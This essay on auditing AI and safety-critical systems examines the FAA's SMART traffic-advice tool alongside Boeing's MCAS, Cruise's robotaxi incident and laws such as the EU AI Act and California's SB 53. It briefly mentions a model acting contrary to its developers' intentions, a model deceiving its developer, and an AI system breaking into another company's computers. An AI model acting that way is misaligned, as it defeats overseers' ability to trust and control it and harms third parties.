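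The FAA extended SMART to the whole country on 10 November. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats complained that they had still received no substantive evidence that anyone had properly validated it. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Several of the eight questions therefore have no public answer, although the FAA may have done the work and not released it. The critics are all from the opposition party and wrote their first letters weeks before an election, but the FAA should be able to answer most of their questions by producing a document.

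### Which rules apply after an update?

Boeing could follow some older rules for the MAX because it was updating an approved aircraft. Makers of medical AI devices in the United States often have a similar advantage. Most such devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have been compared with a still older one, so a series of small differences can add up to a large one.

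After the FDA clears a medical device, the manufacturer decides whether a software change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer decides it could not, it keeps its reasons on file and does not apply for a new clearance. An auditor should read those files, since the FDA may never have seen them. Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, which sets out how they will test each change and what counts as a pass. Such a plan suits software that changes often, provided someone checks the version in use against it.

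The European Union's AI Act has a different gap. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run power grids or screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In general, a system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The postponement therefore gives companies another 16 months to release systems that may never have to comply.

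An important rule for SMART is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Such AI needs testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review and enough training for its operators, according to the 9 October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). An agency can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, or waive a requirement, but only in writing.

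The FAA could argue that SMART only gives advice and controls nothing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that the tool "won't manage airspace". If the FAA made that argument in a written determination before the launch, it followed the procedure, and an auditor could judge whether the reasoning is sound. If it granted a waiver, the case counts as a waived rule. If it did neither and skipped the testing, it broke the rule. Nobody outside the government seems to know which of these happened.

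The FAA's record on IT security is a reason to ask for the document. According to FedScoop, the Transportation Department's Inspector General examined 45 of the FAA's high-impact IT systems between October 2024 and January 2026 and found that the agency was failing to implement baseline security controls. The audit ended before SMART went into use.

### Who rated the hazard, and did they redo it?

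Boeing itself rated the danger of an MCAS failure and did not redo its analysis after making MCAS more powerful. AI companies also rate the risks of their own systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion but does not need approval first.

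California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also leaves the rating to the company. The law covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed about what OpenAI's own safety framework required. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. The group said the framework required these safeguards because OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that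 the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it was interpreting its own requirement after a critic had pointed to a possible breach. An auditor should look for an interpretation dated before the release, along with test results showing that the model lacked the extra ability. If the company arrived at its interpretation only after the release, the framework had little influence on the decision to release.

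SMART is probably much less hazardous than MCAS. A bad recommendation from SMART can't move an aircraft's controls, and controllers still keep aircraft apart. But it could send too many flights into one area and overload the controllers there. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, the record of its hazard assessment for a change to air traffic operations. They also asked how the agency had tested the tool in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

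A rating for three airports may not hold after the expansion to 22 control centres, because one bad data feed could now affect advice across the country at once. If the only signed assessment dates from before 21 September, an auditor should check whether it covered nationwide use.

### Did anyone test the human supervisor's response?

Boeing relied on pilots to react within four seconds and never tested ordinary crews with all the alarms sounding. The FAA's main assurance about SMART is also that people remain in charge. FAA specialists validate its recommendations, and local controllers can refuse them, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report.

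Several layers of review can be very effective. Suppose that the Washington specialists, the command centre and the local managers each catch 90 percent of bad recommendations, and that each judges independently. The share that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

But if the command centre and the local managers trust whatever the specialists have approved, the share is 1 in 10. These invented figures illustrate why three reviewers are not necessarily safer than one. The 9 October letter cites research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice, which gets worse when people are overworked. The United States is short of air traffic controllers.

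The FAA could test each layer of checks by mixing known bad recommendations in with normal ones in a simulation and counting how many each layer catches. The reviewers should not know which recommendations are planted or when they will appear. The FAA could also publish how often reviewers reject real recommendations. A very low rejection rate might mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking, and the results from the planted errors would help distinguish the two.

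Training is another open question. The lawmakers wrote that, according to several sources, frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. The FAA could reasonably argue that most controllers did not need training, because the advice reaches them through their usual channels as ordinary requests to reroute flights. That argument is weaker for managers who have to decide whether the requests make sense.

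Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, had called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries. He still wanted feedback from controllers and "independently verified testing".

The EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, resist automation bias and stop it. The Act does not explicitly require a provider to measure how often ordinary users notice a mistake. A company could therefore comply on paper by adding a stop button and a page of warnings.

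### What must the operator disclose?

Boeing did not have to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, left out the most serious part of what its car had done, even though it was required to report it.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a crash, but here it made her injuries worse.

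Federal rules required Cruise to report a serious crash quickly and to update the report ten days later. Neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise met regulators the day after the crash and tried to show them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection interrupted the video and that Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that the company had set out to deceive them.

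The reports broke a rule, and anyone who compared them with the car's video would have seen what they left out. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw record as well as the company's account.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. These deadlines apply only to events that legally count as incidents. California's definition covers mostly events that cause death or injury, but also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer. It might not cover an AI system that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Near misses are often the best warning available, so an auditor should ask for the company's internal incident log as well as the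 reports required by law.

The FAA has published some results for SMART, which it says helped to reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The FAA also told The Dallas Morning News about a cargo flight that SMART had helped to shorten, but did not identify the flight, so nobody outside the agency can check the example.

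These figures measure benefits. To judge safety, an auditor would need to know how many recommendations SMART made, how many the reviewers rejected and why. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the sample is small. When there are no failures in a number of independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by that number, at 95 percent confidence:

3 / 180 = 1 in 60

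After about three months of near-weekly meetings, airlines still did not know whether controllers would use the FAA's AI tool themselves or whether airline staff needed training, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. They became calmer when officials told them the FAA would use the tool only in a limited way at first.

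### Who pays the checker, and who can overrule them?

Boeing employed the people who checked its designs for the FAA. Under the EU's AI Act, the providers of most high-risk systems will check their own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside body to check compliance, the provider generally chooses and pays that body, just as the factories in the Gujarat pollution trial chose and paid their auditors.

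SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could comply by describing very little. The law does more for employees. It bars developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. As with Boeing's Speak Up system, an auditor should find out whether staff believe the channel is anonymous.

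The FAA bought and operates SMART, and is also the national safety regulator. A separate FAA office oversees the air traffic arm with some independence, but both report to the same administrator. The 9 October letter asks which official decided that SMART was ready for use, and whether the Transportation Department's leadership directed or approved the launch date. If the department set the date first, the safety staff may have had little chance to object.

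The November letter cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. These allegations are unproven. Settling them would require interviewing the employees without their managers present and comparing any changes in their jobs with the dates of their objections.

The FAA does not pay or supervise the GAO, so a GAO review would be independent. The committee members asked the GAO to review the FAA's management of safety risks, the measures it uses to evaluate SMART and its strategy for deploying the tool. But the GAO can only make recommendations, and its reviews usually take many months. SMART was already running nationwide four weeks after the request.

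### What does the release schedule reward?

SMART's published results, like the targets on the MAX programme, are mostly things that are easy to count. Minutes and gallons saved are good measures of the tool's usefulness, but staff who work towards them have no particular reason to check whether the tool gives bad advice.

The timetable is more worrying. Bedford had said a 90-day test would come before any wider rollout. Ninety days from 21 September was 20 December, but the FAA added control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, then went nationwide after only 50 days. Ryan notes that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

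The FAA may have had a good reason to expand use early. If the early results were clear and the risk was low, waiting another 40 days would have delayed the benefits for little gain. The evaluation may also be continuing alongside the wider use. A document from before the launch that set out which results would justify an early expansion would support the FAA's decision. If the FAA chose its criteria after seeing the results, or never had any, the 90-day test was a formality at best.

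The supplier's incentives are unclear too. Air Space Intelligence won the $875 million, 12-year contract in June 2026, about three months before the launch. An auditor should check whether any payment depended on the September date or on the number of centres using the tool, and whether the company loses anything if the tool's advice is poor.

AI developers face pressure from competitors as well as from customers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that stopping while rivals carried on would not make the world safer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

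The delay is better evidence than a promise because it sets Anthropic back while its rivals keep working. The setback may be small, since smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also chose the delay freely and can end it at any time. The old commitment was supposed to apply even when a pause was inconvenient, but the company was able to remove it.

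SB 53 makes the difference between a commitment and a voluntary delay more important. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, but the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Once the developer removes a commitment, the state can no longer enforce it, and a voluntary delay gives the state nothing to enforce instead. An auditor would want to know which test results Anthropic needs before it starts training, and whether a bad result would extend the delay.

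### What stops the system after a first failure?

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash because it expected pilots to cope once they had been warned. California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted faster with Cruise, suspending the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a crash involving one of its cars. Cruise needed a permit to operate, and the department could withdraw it if the cars were unsafe or the company had misrepresented their safety, without having to prove that another crash was likely.

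The department could have acted sooner with full information, but it said it first learned of the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. A regulator's power to stop a system is therefore much less useful if the operator controls what the regulator knows.

SB 53 provides for fines but doesn't give California a similar permit that it could suspend. The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Such an order would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

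SMART should be fairly easy to stop, since it only gives advice. The FAA could return to the methods it used before September, provided its staff stay in practice. The lawmakers have asked what backups exist if SMART fails, and the answer is not public. The FAA also hasn't published any conditions under which it would switch the tool off. It could suspend SMART in any region where reviewers reject more than a set share of its recommendations as unsafe. The FAA would have to choose that share in advance and name someone who could suspend the tool without asking the officials who had promoted it.

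On 13 November, three days after SMART's nationwide launch, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to halt departures across the country for nearly five hours, disrupting travel for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is a good technical reason, and there is no evidence against it. But the FAA was clearing its own tool, so an outside investigator should still be able to see the system logs.

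### What does a breach cost?

Cruise paid three penalties for its incomplete reporting:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission;
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator;
- $500,000 as a criminal fine, after it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million. When General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, so the penalties came to less than one day of those savings.

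Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It stopped all driverless operations within days, its chief executive resigned the next month, and it then cut about a quarter of its staff. When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, it also blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the suspension was not the only reason. The limit on Boeing's production likewise put more pressure on that company than its fines did.

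The new AI laws differ greatly in what they can charge. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for a larger company it is even less. New York will be able to charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the limit is:

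3% × €20 billion = €600 million

These are maximums, and an auditor should give more weight to what regulators collect. After the allegation against OpenAI, the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is normal practice, but other companies learn little from it about how the state interprets the law. They would learn more from even a small penalty with published reasons.

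Fines would make little sense for the FAA, because taxpayers would pay them. Under the White House memorandum, an agency is supposed to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements, unless it has a waiver. That would be a serious consequence, but the Transportation Department decides whether SMART is high-impact and whether to waive a requirement. The department's secretary has promoted the tool. Congress can hold hearings or restrict the FAA's funding, but either would need more support than a letter from 24 members of one party.
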